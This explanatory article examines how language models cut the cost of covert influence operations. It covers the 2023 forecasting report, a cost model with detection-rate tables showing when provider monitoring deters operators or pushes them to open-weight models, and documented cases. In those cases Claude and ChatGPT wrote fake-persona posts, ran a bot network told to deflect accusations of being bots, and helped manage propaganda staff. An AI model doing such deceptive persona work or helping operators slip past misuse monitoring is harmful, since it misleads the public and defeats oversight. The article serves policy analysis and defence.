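# How generative language models lower the cost of influence operations

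## The 2023 report and its predictions

An influence operation is a covert or deceptive effort to influence the opinions of a target audience. Its message may be true or false, and its sponsor may be a foreign intelligence service, a ruling party targeting its own voters, or a marketing firm working for a client. By the start of 2023, Meta and Twitter had removed well over a hundred such operations from dozens of countries. The Internet Research Agency (IRA), a Russian "troll farm" in Saint Petersburg, ran the best known of these, and its staff posed online as Black Americans and as conservative activists. Russia used hundreds of people to interfere in the 2016 US presidential election.

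People had to write the posts used in influence operations. A language model, an AI system trained on large amounts of text that can write new text on request, could do part of that work. Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*, tried to work out how this would affect who runs influence operations, how they run them, and what the messages are like. They wanted the analysis ready before propagandists were using the technology at scale.

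### Where the report came from

The six authors came from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group; the Stanford Internet Observatory, which investigates manipulation on social media; and OpenAI, the company behind the GPT language models. They held a two-day workshop with 30 experts on AI, influence operations and policy in October 2021, and published the report in January 2023. The report does not represent a consensus of the workshop participants. The authors warned that several of them worked for AI developers, which might bias their view.

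Two of the six, Micah Musser and Katerina Sedova, had already worked on CSET's *Truth, Lies, and Automation*, a May 2021 study of the same question. That team had free access to GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading model and not yet open to the public, and tested it on six tasks common in disinformation campaigns. GPT-3 excelled at the simplest, writing many short messages on one theme, such as climate change denial. It did well at expanding a headline into a story and reasonably well at rewriting a news article with a new slant. It easily imitated the style of the QAnon conspiracy theory, though the researchers could not tell how potential followers would react.

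For the last two tasks, a person wrote GPT-3's prompts and picked the best results. This human-machine team needed only minutes to produce credible messages aimed at particular religious or racial groups. In a survey, the share of people opposed to sanctions on China doubled after they read five of the team's short messages. The effect was large, but the study measured only survey answers, and it tested GPT-3 together with human selection. Axios' *The disinformation threat from text-generating AI* (2021) quoted the researchers' judgment that no existing autonomous system "could replace the entirety of the IRA". Ben Buchanan, one of the researchers, said GPT-3's real power was its ability to scale.

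### Three limits on a campaign

Goldstein and colleagues begin with operators' goals. Some operations aim to activate people who already hold a belief. In 2016 the IRA used Facebook to organize a protest and a counter-protest outside an Islamic center in Houston, neither of which would otherwise have happened. Others aim to persuade. In the 1980s the Soviet Union spread the claim that the US government had created HIV in a laboratory, and a 2005 study found that 27% of African Americans still believed it. Others aim to distract. Attention on social media is scarce, so an operator can bury an unwelcome story by drawing attention to something else, without persuading anyone.

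Three things limit such campaigns. The first is resources, meaning how many writers an operator can pay and how many accounts it can obtain. The second is message quality, since people tend to dismiss weak arguments and messages that contradict what they already think. The third is the risk of detection. Platforms look for fake accounts, and an operator that expects to lose its accounts soon has little reason to spend months building believable personas.

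The 2023 report's central idea is that a language model could ease all three limits at once. The model supplies cheap labor, writes fluently in languages and idioms the operator may not know well, and words each message differently, which removes one of the easiest clues for investigators to spot.

How much this matters depends on the operator's aim. An operator who only wants to distract people hardly needs better prose, so the gain there is mostly volume. A campaign that becomes easier and cheaper to run may still not change what people think. Researchers usually measure influence operations by clicks and shares, which are poor proxies for influence, and one study of American Twitter users in late 2017 found no substantial effect on their political attitudes from interacting with IRA accounts. The 2023 report also describes a harm that doesn't require persuasion. People who learn that fakes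 are everywhere may start to distrust honest sources too, and even clumsy propaganda can have this effect if there is enough of it.

### Seven predictions

The authors organized their forecasts using a scheme from Camille François, then at the network analysis firm Graphika. In *Actors, Behaviors, Content* (2019), François divided a disinformation campaign into who runs it, how they run it, and what it says. François intended this "ABC" for regulators, observing that the American public worried mostly about actors, technology companies about behavior, and governments about content, and arguing that each of the three needs its own remedies.

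A hoax from September 2014 illustrates all three parts of the scheme. Twitter accounts reported toxic fumes from a chemical accident in St. Mary Parish, Louisiana. The content, including the images, was false. The behavior was deceptive because coordinated accounts imitated a spontaneous local panic. The actor was the IRA, though the platforms and the US government took years to confirm this. The scheme has no letter for how messages reach people, and Brookings' *Adding a D to the ABC disinformation framework* later proposed one, for distribution. The omission matters here because using a model to write a post does not by itself bring the post any readers.

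Goldstein and colleagues made two predictions about actors. They expected more propagandists, and more kinds of them, because groups that could not afford a staff of writers might manage with a model and a few people. They supported this with an inequality comparing the time it takes to write a post with the time it takes to check one. They also expected firms for hire to become more important. Political actors were already outsourcing campaigns to companies, some of which looked like ordinary marketing or public relations agencies. A firm that automates its writing can underbid one that does not. It also has an advantage over a government's own trolls because, if AI companies restrict who may use their models, a marketing agency will probably still get access, since it has many legitimate uses for them.

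The report makes three predictions about behavior. The first is that campaigns would grow once models could replace or assist human writers in mass messaging and in filling fake news sites. The second is that existing tactics would get cheaper. The report's example is cross-platform testing, in which operators try out content on one platform, watch the reaction and then spread it to others. A model would give them more versions to test. The third is that new tactics would appear, built on text that a model writes on the spot for one reader.

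Personalized articles are one such tactic. A website can already send different readers to different articles, but a person has to write each one. Sorting readers by five age groups, two sexes and fifty states would take 500 versions of an article, which is impractical for a human staff but easy for a model. It is less clear whether this would be worth doing. The 2023 report says that depends on how much more persuasive tailored text is than one good article for everybody, and it leaves that question open.

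The other new tactic is to use chatbots that argue with targets one-to-one, as social media personas, over email or disguised as customer support. The report cited an experiment in which talking with a chatbot changed people's intentions about getting a COVID-19 vaccine, and suggested that chatbots built on language models could be even more powerful.

The remaining two predictions are about content. Messages would become more credible and persuasive, especially when propagandists write for a culture they don't know well. Investigators have exposed fake personas through misused idioms, recurring grammatical errors, and even backticks typed in place of apostrophes, mistakes that language models rarely make.

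Propaganda would also be harder to discover, because copypasta, identical or nearly identical text posted by many accounts, would disappear. Between 2014 and 2016, operators often used networks of bots to push a topic into the trending lists. Writing fresh text for thousands of accounts was too much work, so the bots posted the same text repeatedly, which exposed the network. Twitter then reduced the weight of bots in its trending algorithm, and some well-funded states moved to fewer, more carefully developed personas that people ran by hand. With a language model, operators can run large networks again without repeating text.

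Long articles had a similar weakness. Russian military intelligence ran a front called the Inside Syria Media Center, whose invented journalists placed articles with sympathetic publications. The front collapsed after an editor noticed that they were plagiarizing one another. Operators linked to the IRA later tried hiring real freelancers who did not know whom they were working for, until some of the freelancers looked into their employer. A model that writes a long article in seconds makes both plagiarism and hired freelancers unnecessary.

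The predictions partly conflict. An operator who uses a model to post far more than before removes an old clue from the text but creates a new one, the rate of posting. The report acknowledged that detection systems would turn to other signals, so "less discoverable" is best read as a claim about the text alone.

### The evidence before 2023

None of this was pure conjecture in January 2023, although the examples came from researchers and hobbyists rather than from propagandists.

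The earliest test involved public comments to government. When the US Federal Communications Commission invited comments on net neutrality in 2017, it received about 22 million, most of them from bots that shuffled synonyms inside a fixed sentence. A sentence with eight slots and three options for each yields 3⁸, or 6,561, versions, but they all share the same template, so analysts could pick out the fakes afterwards. In *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites*, Weiss tested comments generated without a template. He took the smallest version of GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, and trained it further on earlier public comments. Over four days in October 2019, his bot submitted 1,001 comments on Idaho's proposal to change its Medicaid program, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. These were 55.3% of all the comments the federal website received on the proposal.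 He then withdrew them. When he asked 108 survey respondents to tell bot comments from the others, they were right 49.63% of the time, no better than chance.

Goldstein and colleagues reasoned that if a single student could use a bot to submit a thousand comments to a government website, political actors could too. They called him a medical student, but Harvard Gazette's *Why an undergrad flooded government websites with bot comments* (2020) reports that he was a 21-year-old undergraduate, which if anything helps their point. He succeeded partly because the website let a bot submit that many comments, which would have been a problem with any text generator.

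In June 2022 the AI researcher and YouTuber Yannic Kilcher released a video about "GPT-4chan". He had trained a freely available model, GPT-J, on posts from a notoriously hateful board of the forum 4chan, and then run bots on the same board. The Gradient (2022) reported that the bots wrote over 30,000 posts in a few days, half of them within 24 hours. Users were confused at first, but soon concluded from the frequency of the posts that they were dealing with a bot. The 2023 report cites the episode as proof that actors with few resources can do this. It is weaker proof than it looks, because Kilcher was an expert, the project took him about three months, and the bots did not stay hidden.

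In the largest test, conducted in 2020, Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner of Cornell University had students write advocacy letters on six issues, from gun control to taxes, and had GPT-3 generate similar ones. They emailed 32,398 of these letters to 7,132 state legislators and counted the replies, assuming that a busy office would not answer a message that was obviously machine-written. *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*, their account for Brookings, puts the overall gap in response rates at just 2%. The rates were virtually identical on guns and health, but GPT-3's were about 4% lower on policing, reproductive rights and taxes. Some of its letters contained odd errors, such as one in which "Rebecca Johnson" introduced herself as a single father.

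A reply to an email shows that the sender passed for a constituent, but not that the legislator reconsidered anything. The report's evidence on persuasion came mainly from another experiment, in which propaganda articles written by GPT-3 were nearly as persuasive as articles from real covert campaigns. So there was good early evidence on whether models could pass for people and whether one person could produce text in bulk, but very little on whether the text would influence the public outside a survey.

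### What the authors left open

Goldstein and colleagues called their task "inherently speculative" and described the futures they sketched as possibilities, not inevitabilities. They left out images and video, partly because text had received less attention and partly because AI-written text seemed especially hard to recognize. They endorsed none of the countermeasures they surveyed. Their one "high confidence" judgment was that language models would be useful for influence operations. In the short summary, *Forecasting potential misuses of language models for disinformation campaigns*, Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues made a bigger claim with less certainty, that models "will likely transform" such operations.

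How far the change would go depended, they thought, on five "critical unknowns":

- Which new abilities would emerge from ordinary AI research? If bigger models simply turn out to be good at long persuasive conversations, then projects with no interest in propaganda will supply its tools.
- Would models made for influence work better than general ones? A propagandist could train a model on data about what people click, but nobody knew how much that would add.
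- Would actors keep investing heavily in language models? More models mean more chances to get hold of one, legitimately or by theft. On the other hand, an operator who needs only short posts has little reason to pay for anything better.
- Would governments or industries develop norms against using models for propaganda? The authors thought of the taboo on nuclear weapons, which many scholars believe has restrained states where a cost-benefit calculation would not.
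- When would easy tools for generating text reach the public? Fake profile pictures had become commonplace in influence operations after websites began to offer AI-generated faces to anyone who asked, and text might go the same way.

The last question was largely settled before the report came out. According to its table on the state of the technology in 2022, no free online tool could yet generate arbitrary state-of-the-art text at scale. But on November 30, 2022, OpenAI, one of the three institutions behind the report, released such a tool (The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now* quotes that day's announcement). OpenAI (2022) made ChatGPT free to use during what it called a research preview, and within two months ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users.

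## What a propaganda post costs with and without a model

Resources are the easiest limit on a campaign to put into numbers. If an operator pays writers an hourly wage w and each writes L posts an hour, each post costs w/L. At $5 an hour and ten posts an hour, that is 50 cents.

With a language model, the same person generates drafts, reads them and keeps the good ones. The cost then depends on two further quantities. The usable share, p, is the fraction of the model's outputs that the operator could post, perhaps after a light edit. The review speed-up, α, is how many outputs a person can generate and check in the time it takes to write one post. Checking an output costs w/(αL) in wages, and running the model costs a further c. The operator goes through 1/p outputs, on average, to find one worth posting. A usable post therefore costs

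(w/(αL) + c) / p

and the model pays whenever this comes to less than w/L. Since c is usually tiny next to the wage, we can drop it. The wage then cancels out, which leaves α > 1/p. So low pay is not much of a reason to stick with human writers, because the people who check the drafts are just as cheap.

Goldstein and colleagues used this inequality to support their prediction of more propagandists. In their example, 20% of a model's outputs are usable, so a person has to read five to find one. If reading five posts takes as long as writing one, the operator breaks even, and any improvement in the model saves money. They considered this a very moderate assumption even for the models of 2022, at least for unsophisticated operations.

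### Filling in the numbers

Micah Musser, one of the report's six authors, develops the argument in full in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (2023). Very little is public about what trolls earn, so the paper relies on job advertisements and press reports, nearly all of them about Russia. The IRA's advertisements from 2014 and 2015 offered the equivalent of $2.86 to $9.53 an hour in 2022 dollars. In 2022, a reporter from the St. Petersburg outlet Fontanka applied to Cyber Front Z, a group with apparent ties to the IRA, and was offered the equivalent of $1.41 to $2.78 an hour. The job required 200 comments a shift, or 20 to 25 an hour. According to an older report, the IRA's Twitter staff wrote only five or six posts an hour.

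Musser drew wages and output at random from these ranges 10,000 times. A human-written post cost from $0.06 to $1.91, with a mean of $0.44.

Nobody had measured α for propagandists, so Musser borrowed it from studies of programmers who accept or reject code suggested by AI, and sampled values from 2 to 10. α is the least certain input, and it affects the break-even point more than any other. On average, the model began to save money when about 25% of its outputs were usable, with a 95% interval from 12% to 51%.

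A usable share of 25% is easy to reach. In an experiment Musser cites, GPT-3 wrote 18 propaganda articles and only two missed the intended thesis, so 89% were usable by a lenient standard. The usable share, p, also depends partly on the operator, who can raise it by spending longer on prompts and edits, though this lowers α. Developers can lower p by training a model to refuse such requests.

At p = 0.75, Musser estimated that a campaign of 10 million posts would save over $3 million, roughly two-thirds of its writing costs, with a 95% interval of $430,000 to $9.4 million. States can operate at that scale. Musser inferred about 17 million posts each for Serbia and Saudi Arabia, and 15 million for Turkey, from data that Twitter released on operations it had removed between 2018 and 2021. Some of these posts would have cost far less than 44 cents, however. Many of the Saudi and Egyptian posts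 were automated quotations from the Quran, and a language model could write better posts but hardly for less money.

Suppose w/L = $0.44, c = $0.01 and α = 5. Each output then costs 1 cent to generate and 8.8 cents to check, or 9.8 cents in all. If three in four outputs are usable, a post costs 9.8/0.75, or about 13 cents, which is 70% less than the 44 cents it costs without the model. If only one in four is usable, a post costs about 39 cents, a saving of 11%. If fewer than about 22% are usable, posts cost less without the model.

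### When the provider is watching

All this assumes that nobody interferes, but many propagandists will use a model hosted by its provider, which can look for misuse and close accounts. Musser accounted for this with a detection rate, λ, the probability per output that the provider notices and shuts the operator out. Getting back in then takes a worker between half an hour and two hours, which costs $6.84 on average. Every output carries this risk, including those the operator throws away, so monitoring adds λ × $6.84 to the cost of each output.

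The table shows what this does to the cost of a usable post in the worked case, where a hand-written one costs $0.44.

| Usable share (p) | No monitoring | λ = 0.1% | λ = 1% | λ = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | $0.39 | $0.42 | $0.67 | $3.13 |
| 0.75 | $0.13 | $0.14 | $0.22 | $1.04 |
| 1.00 | $0.10 | $0.10 | $0.17 | $0.78 |

A detection costs as much as 15 or 16 hand-written posts. At a detection rate of 10%, the operator pays that once every ten outputs and gets at most ten posts in return, so no model is good enough to keep the operator from going back to writing by hand. At 0.1%, the operator gets about a thousand outputs between detections, and the penalty adds less than a cent to each post when p is 0.75. Musser found that, for a model of that quality, the provider would need to catch about 4% of outputs (95% interval 0.9% to 12%) to deter the operator completely.

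These figures hold only if the alternative to the hosted model is human labor. The operator may instead download an open-weight model, which anyone can run without the developer being able to monitor its use. If that model is 90% as good, p falls from 0.75 to 0.675, and a post in the worked case costs 14.5 cents instead of 13.1. The operator switches once monitoring adds more than that 1.4-cent difference, which happens at a detection rate of about 0.16%. After that, better detection by the hosted model's provider no longer raises the operator's costs. Over 10 million posts, monitoring can add at most about $145,000 to those costs, compared with about $3.1 million if no open-weight model were available.

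Musser estimates a cap of under $250,000 for an open-weight model that is 90% as good, as long as both models produce usable text more than half the time. Elsewhere in the paper, he gives $740,000 for a smaller gap in quality (0.75 against 0.70), which is hard to reconcile with his formula, since it yields about $100,000.

The penalty may be too low, since it covers only the labor of opening a new account. An operator loses far more than an hour's wages if a provider recognizes the operation and the whole network is exposed as a result. Musser also doubted that propagandists always look for the cheapest option. Deepfaked video remained a minor part of Russian operations for years after the technology existed, which suggests to him that ease of use matters more than capability. Some operators might give up after a refusal or a closed account rather than set up their own model, in which case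 monitoring does more good than the cap implies.

### Training a model for the job

An operator could also build a better model for propaganda, which was one of the unknowns in the 2023 report. Musser assumed that it would cost $600 to fine-tune an open-weight model, meaning to train it further on examples of the task, so that 85% of its outputs were usable. Compared with using an equally good hosted model that has a 0.1% detection rate, fine-tuning would pay for itself after roughly 130,000 outputs.

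Training a model from scratch saves money only at a very large scale. Musser used an estimate of GPT-3's training cost, $4.6 million, and generously assumed that every output would be usable. The only saving over the $600 model comes from the 15% of outputs that a reviewer no longer has to reject. Each avoided rejection saves a few cents, so it takes about 410 million outputs in total to recover the investment. One study that Musser cites estimates that the Chinese government fabricates about 448 million social media comments a year, but many separate officials write them, and none would write enough alone to recover the cost of a model. Someone else might also release a better model for free.

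Training has become cheaper since, but so have the alternatives. Musser concludes that even states would rarely gain from secretly training their own model. That conclusion depends on the gap between a custom model and a free one, which cheaper training doesn't widen. But if the custom model needed no human supervision, the $4.6 million spent on training it would pay for itself, compared with writing by hand, after 10.7 million posts. Several governments had already put more than that on Twitter.

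### Cheaper models and missing reviewers

The cost of running a model has fallen steeply since Musser wrote. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a model could score 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another model could do it for 0.04 cents. Benchmarks are an imperfect guide to the price of real work, and the rate of decline varies a lot with the task. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates ranging from threefold to a thousandfold a year. Propaganda is already very cheap to generate. In *VEX-Bench* (2026), a test of how hard AI-written misinformation is to verify, cheap models wrote a full false article for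 about a tenth of a cent, while the searching and reading an AI agent did to fact-check it cost over 20 cents.

A cheaper model saves little for an operator who keeps a human reviewer. In the worked case, the reviewer accounts for 8.8 of the 9.8 cents that each output costs. Cutting the cost of running the model from one cent to a tenth of a cent lowers the cost of a usable post from 13 cents to 12, and with a free model the post would still cost almost 12.

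Ten million posts cost $4.4 million by hand and about $1.3 million with a model and a reviewer. Dropping the reviewer saves proportionally more, bringing the cost to $100,000 at Musser's price of a cent per output, or $10,000 at a tenth of a cent. The cost of propaganda falls in proportion to the price of AI only when no one reviews the output.

An operator who drops the reviewer publishes the bad outputs too. This may be fine for a campaign meant only to distract, and Musser and Goldstein et al. both thought such a campaign could tolerate errors from the models they knew. Dropping the reviewer is riskier for a persona that has to stay credible for months, because one absurd reply can expose the account. The relevant number is then how often the model makes a mistake that serious, which neither p nor a benchmark score measures.

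Some evidence suggests that models can hold a persona without help. *AI Propaganda factories with language models* (2025) reports that small models, which an operator could run privately, produced personas whose manner of expression stayed very stable across contexts. This consistency might also help investigators find them. *IO Factory* (2026) simulates whole campaigns run by groups of agents, which are AI systems that act on their own over time. The agents keep fixed identities and work toward a shared goal. The people reading their posts are simulated too, so the study can't show whether unsupervised agents would survive on a real platform, or for how long.

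### What else a campaign pays for

Writing is only one item in a campaign's budget. If it makes up 20% of the total, a 70% saving on writing cuts the total by 14%, and even free text would cut it by only 20%. Musser concedes that maintaining a large stock of accounts often costs more than producing content. He leaves accounts out because he considers an existing outlet that has already paid for them and is deciding whether to start using a model.

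A figure in Musser's notes puts an upper limit on the share of the IRA's budget that went to writing. The estimated budget for 2014 was $10 million, with half set aside for cash payments, probably the salaries of its 600 employees. If all of them had been writers, a 70% saving on salaries would have cut the budget by 35%. Many presumably did other work, so the real figure would be lower.

Accounts have a market price. Opening one usually requires entering a code that the platform sends to a phone number, and vendors with racks of SIM cards sell these verifications in bulk. The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index tracks their prices for more than 500 platforms in 197 countries, according to the *Science* paper behind it, *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025). The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025) gives global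 averages of $0.08 for Meta, $0.10 for X, $0.89 for Telegram and $1.02 for WhatsApp. Prices also vary by country, averaging $0.10 in the United Kingdom, $0.26 in the United States and $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards are expensive and buyers must show photo ID.

At these prices, an account on X costs less than a single hand-written post. A newcomer who wants to put out 10,000 posts, and expects X to close each account after ten, needs a thousand accounts, which cost about $100. The posts cost $4,400 by hand, $1,300 with a model and a reviewer, and at most $100 with a model alone. Writing by hand would take up nearly all of this operator's budget, so the objection about budget shares is much weaker here. The figures are better evidence that models will increase the number of propagandists than that they will save large state operations a lot of money.

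But an operator who buys a verification gets only an empty account, with no followers or history, and registration can fail. When the Cambridge researchers tried to register fake US Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one big vendor and over 90% with another. Account prices also rise with demand. In the 30 days before 61 national elections, they rose by an average of 12% on Telegram and 15% on WhatsApp. Users of those apps can see which country a phone number comes from, so an operator needs local numbers. The researchers found no link between elections and prices on Facebook or Instagram, where most people won't notice that an account commenting on an American election is Russian.

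Prices in the same market suggest that text may not have been scarce even before ChatGPT. A 2022 study cited by the University of Cambridge found that about ten euros bought 200 fake comments on a typical social media post, or roughly five cents each, including the accounts. That is less than half the cost of a post in the worked case with a model and a reviewer, though the comments were probably much cruder than a good troll's work.

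### Attention as the scarce input

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argued in *Misinformation reloaded?* that false stories were already abundant, free and easy to make, yet the average internet user consumed very little of them. Most of the consumption came from a small group of very active users who went looking for such stories, often strong partisans or people with little trust in institutions. More supply can't do much when the audience's demand is already met, and it doesn't give anyone more time to read. On this view, the main constraint is the cost of reaching people rather than the cost of creating the message.

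*Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) reviewed the 2024 elections and concluded that generative AI did not have the large effects many had predicted, and that traditional sources of influence mattered more.

They make a strong case that more propaganda doesn't automatically mean more influence. Their case is less effective against the cost argument, which is about whether operators will use models, since a propagandist can save money even on a campaign that nobody reads. It is also about misinformation, which is only part of what influence operations spread. They limited their claim mostly to wealthy democracies with competitive media, and in 2023 they set aside as speculative the possibility that chatbots might build relationships with people and then mislead them.

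In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) estimated the cost of persuading people with a chatbot, including the cost of recruiting them. They spent $199.74 on Meta ads inviting people to chat about politics and got 55 conversations. Including about 5 cents to run the model, each conversation cost $3.68. In their survey experiments, support for a policy was still about 5 percentage points higher roughly a month after a conversation, so they assumed one lasting convert for every 20 conversations, at $74 each. Paying people a dollar to take part lowered the cost per convert to $53, and recruiting them through the survey platform Prolific lowered it to $48.

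The chatbot looks cheap next to ordinary video ads, which Chen and colleagues estimated cost $100 per persuaded voter, but the two estimates rest on very different assumptions. They assumed that the chatbot's full effect in the survey would carry over to real life, but that only 1% of the ads' effect would, the lowest guess among the 12 experts they consulted. The median guess was 14%, which would put the ads at about $7 per persuaded voter. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions may favor the chatbot.

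The chatbot is also hard to use at scale. Of 8,253 people who saw an ad offering payment, 73 said at least two things to the chatbot. At that rate, showing the ad to 130 million American adults would produce about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 votes.

In the first of these trials, the model cost 5 cents of the $3.68, and almost all the rest was spent finding someone willing to talk. A free model would take one dollar off the $74. A covert operator would pay for accounts instead of ads, since a fake persona can start a conversation in someone's replies or private messages. Chen and colleagues did not test that, and they left open whether flooding social media with posts might be cheaper than talking to people one at a time.

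## How operations have used language models, and with what effect

Propagandists began using language models soon after the public did. In May 2024 OpenAI reported five influence operations that had used its tools, two from Russia and one each from China, Iran and Israel. By October 2026 it had exposed 30 operations, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

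Most of the evidence comes from the model developers OpenAI and Anthropic, because a provider can read what operators ask its model to do. But a provider sees only the operators it catches using its own models. Some operators use different models at different stages of their work, as OpenAI notes in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), so a provider may see only part of a campaign. Anthropic also reports its most notable cases rather than typical ones. These reports therefore can't show how many operations use AI, or whether the number is rising. In 2024 Josh Goldstein, the lead author of the 2023 report, told GZERO Media that "we should not over-index on OpenAI's most recent report".

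Providers may also have a stake in what they expose. In June 2026 OpenAI described accounts of Chinese origin that posed as Americans opposed to new data centers. CyberScoop noted that OpenAI is not neutral because it wants to build data centers, though OpenAI did not claim that propaganda was driving the opposition.

Both companies rate operations on the Breakout Scale, which measures how far an operation has spread beyond its own accounts. Ben Nimmo, now an investigator at OpenAI, devised it in 2020. It has six categories:

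1. The content stays on one platform and doesn't spread beyond the operation's own community.
2. It appears on several platforms without breaking out, or breaks out on only one.
3. It reaches real communities on several platforms.
4. It crosses from social media into other media, such as newspapers or radio.
5. Prominent people amplify it.
6. It provokes a policy response, violence or some other concrete action.

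Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024) reported that none of the five operations from May 2024 rose above Category Two. A high rating means that a story spread widely, not that people believed it. A low rating may only mean that the provider stepped in early, since Anthropic sometimes finds an operation while it is still being built.

### Actors: more firms for hire, mostly familiar sponsors

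The prediction about propaganda firms has held up well. In 2025 Anthropic exposed a service that used Claude to run more than a hundred political personas for several clients. Claude wrote the personas' comments and decided when each one should comment, like or share. Candid.Technology reported at least four campaigns on the network. The accounts had instructions to respond with humor or sarcasm when accused of being bots.

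LKM Company, a digital advertising agency in France, is the kind of business that Goldstein and colleagues expected to keep its access to models. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the agency used Claude to fill about 70 fake local news sites with at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages. More than 250 fake X accounts commented on the stories. The network took different political sides, apparently depending on who was paying. Anthropic found no sign that the stories spread beyond the network and rated the operation Category Two.

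An Istanbul company, BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, sold access to a platform aimed at Malaysian voters, with about a thousand fake accounts and a fake news site. The operation was also in Category Two.

It is harder to tell whether there are more propagandists overall. Many of the sponsors were already running operations before ChatGPT existed, including those behind Russia's Doppelganger and China's Spamouflage, which Michigan Public (2024) named among the first users of OpenAI's tools. The visible newcomers are mainly companies. Small groups may also have started, but nobody counted such groups before 2023, and investigators rarely look into an operation too poor to hire writers. The evidence partly supports the prediction that more kinds of actors would run influence operations, but it is much weaker than the evidence about firms for hire.

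The most ambitious plans come from GoLaxy, a Chinese company whose internal documents leaked in 2025. According to a Lawfare podcast, the documents outline a "Smart Propaganda System" that collects millions of data points a day, builds psychological profiles and generates personas. The podcast also covers operations aimed at Hong Kong's 2020 protests and Taiwan's 2024 election. But Sadek and Fulde-Hardy (2025) wrote in *Cheap Tricks*, a study for Graphika, that they had not yet seen compelling evidence of a campaign as sophisticated as the documents suggest.

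### Behaviors: more output, and a lot of office work

Sadek and Fulde-Hardy checked the 2023 predictions against nine documented operations. They found that AI had made campaigns faster and larger, but the content was mostly poor and few real people engaged with it. CopyCop, a Russian network with links to military intelligence, set up more than 200 websites in 2025. Shadow Play, a pro-China network on YouTube, had produced over 4,500 video essays with AI voices by 2023. Its channels received 120 million views, but some videos had no comments, and many of the comments on others were probably fake.

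Campaigns grew, as predicted, and existing tactics got cheaper. But operators didn't always use models where the 2023 report predicted they would. Two Russian operations exposed in 2026, for example, still relied on plagiarism and unwitting staff.

The first was the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts in Israel that listed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its members. It published a "sovereignty index" that made Russia look good. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), the operators used ChatGPT mainly to write social media posts promoting the institute's site. Of 36 articles on the site that OpenAI checked, 34 were plagiarized. One, on migration policy, appeared under the name of an Australian professor of food science. The posts got few views, though the operation's Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to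 20,000 followers each. OpenAI placed the operation at the low end of Category Three.

OpenAI named the second operation "Dark Clark" in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026. Its operators, who appeared to be in Russia, tried to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America and to influence politics in Argentina and Bolivia. They seem to have used an invented leader, "Mia Clark", to control the Social Research Center, which presented itself as a research platform on the Indian diaspora in Latin America. The center employed real people in the region, who apparently did their research in good faith. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that much of what the center published was the employees' original work.

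The operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to an unknown superior. Because these reports covered pay scales and decisions about hiring and firing, OpenAI concluded that the group ran the center (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*). The operators also used ChatGPT for some forgeries, including fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. In one recording, Ukraine's consul in Ecuador supposedly insulted Ecuadorians. In another, which circulated during protests in Bolivia in May 2026, a supposed water company employee warned that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The government denied this.

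That same month, by their own account, the operators emailed schools in Lima from a fake education department address. They told the schools to hold events about Ukraine that mentioned Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose memory divides Ukrainians and Poles. Matching stories appeared in the Peruvian and Polish press, some with a reaction from a Polish member of the European Parliament.

Dark Clark was the first operation OpenAI had disrupted that it rated Category Five. News coverage and official denials are better evidence of the operation's effect than the operators' internal reports, because the operators took credit for events they had nothing to do with. The model probably contributed little to the Lima hoax, which needed one email and some knowledge of Polish-Ukrainian history. The local staff gave the center real researchers with real names, which a model couldn't provide.

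In the same report, OpenAI exposed an Iranian operation, "Bogus Bylines". Its operators used ChatGPT for two kinds of propaganda, which allows a rough comparison. They used it to polish long English articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran, and to draft pitches to editors in the names of seven invented journalists. About a dozen outlets ran almost 100 of these articles between July 2025 and October 2026, and one had nearly 2 million Facebook followers. The operators also generated batches of comments in English and Persian, which got few likes or replies. OpenAI rated the articles Category Four and the comments Category Two.

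The articles did better because they appeared in outlets that already had an audience. Not all of them needed an editor's approval, however. Bot Mutiny notes that one persona posted in the community section of Daily Kos, an American political site, where staff do not review posts in advance. Even the published articles often drew little reaction from readers.

Anthropic's cases support the same conclusion. The operations that reached the widest authentic audiences did so through state media. In the Central African Republic, a Russian-speaking operator used Claude to produce material that Radio Lengo Songo broadcast daily. Anthropic rated this operation Category Four, but the Russian mercenary company Wagner had reportedly founded and funded the station in 2017, long before the operator had a language model. Here too, much of the work was management. Claude drafted staff contracts and criteria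 for scoring employees' articles, and it recommended whom to dismiss.

### New tactics: agents, and writing for chatbots

Goldstein and colleagues also expected propagandists to generate text on the spot for individual readers and to use chatbots that argue with targets one-to-one. Operators have tailored propaganda to groups. LKM rewrote the same story in opposite political directions for different audiences, and the Malaysian platform profiled voters in all 222 parliamentary constituencies. One-to-one persuasion is much rarer in the public record. In the closest case, Anthropic found operators who had cloned a real activist's account to hold live conversations with his contacts inside Iran. The operators were also compiling profiles of other Iranians' arrest histories, so the purpose may have been surveillance rather than persuasion.

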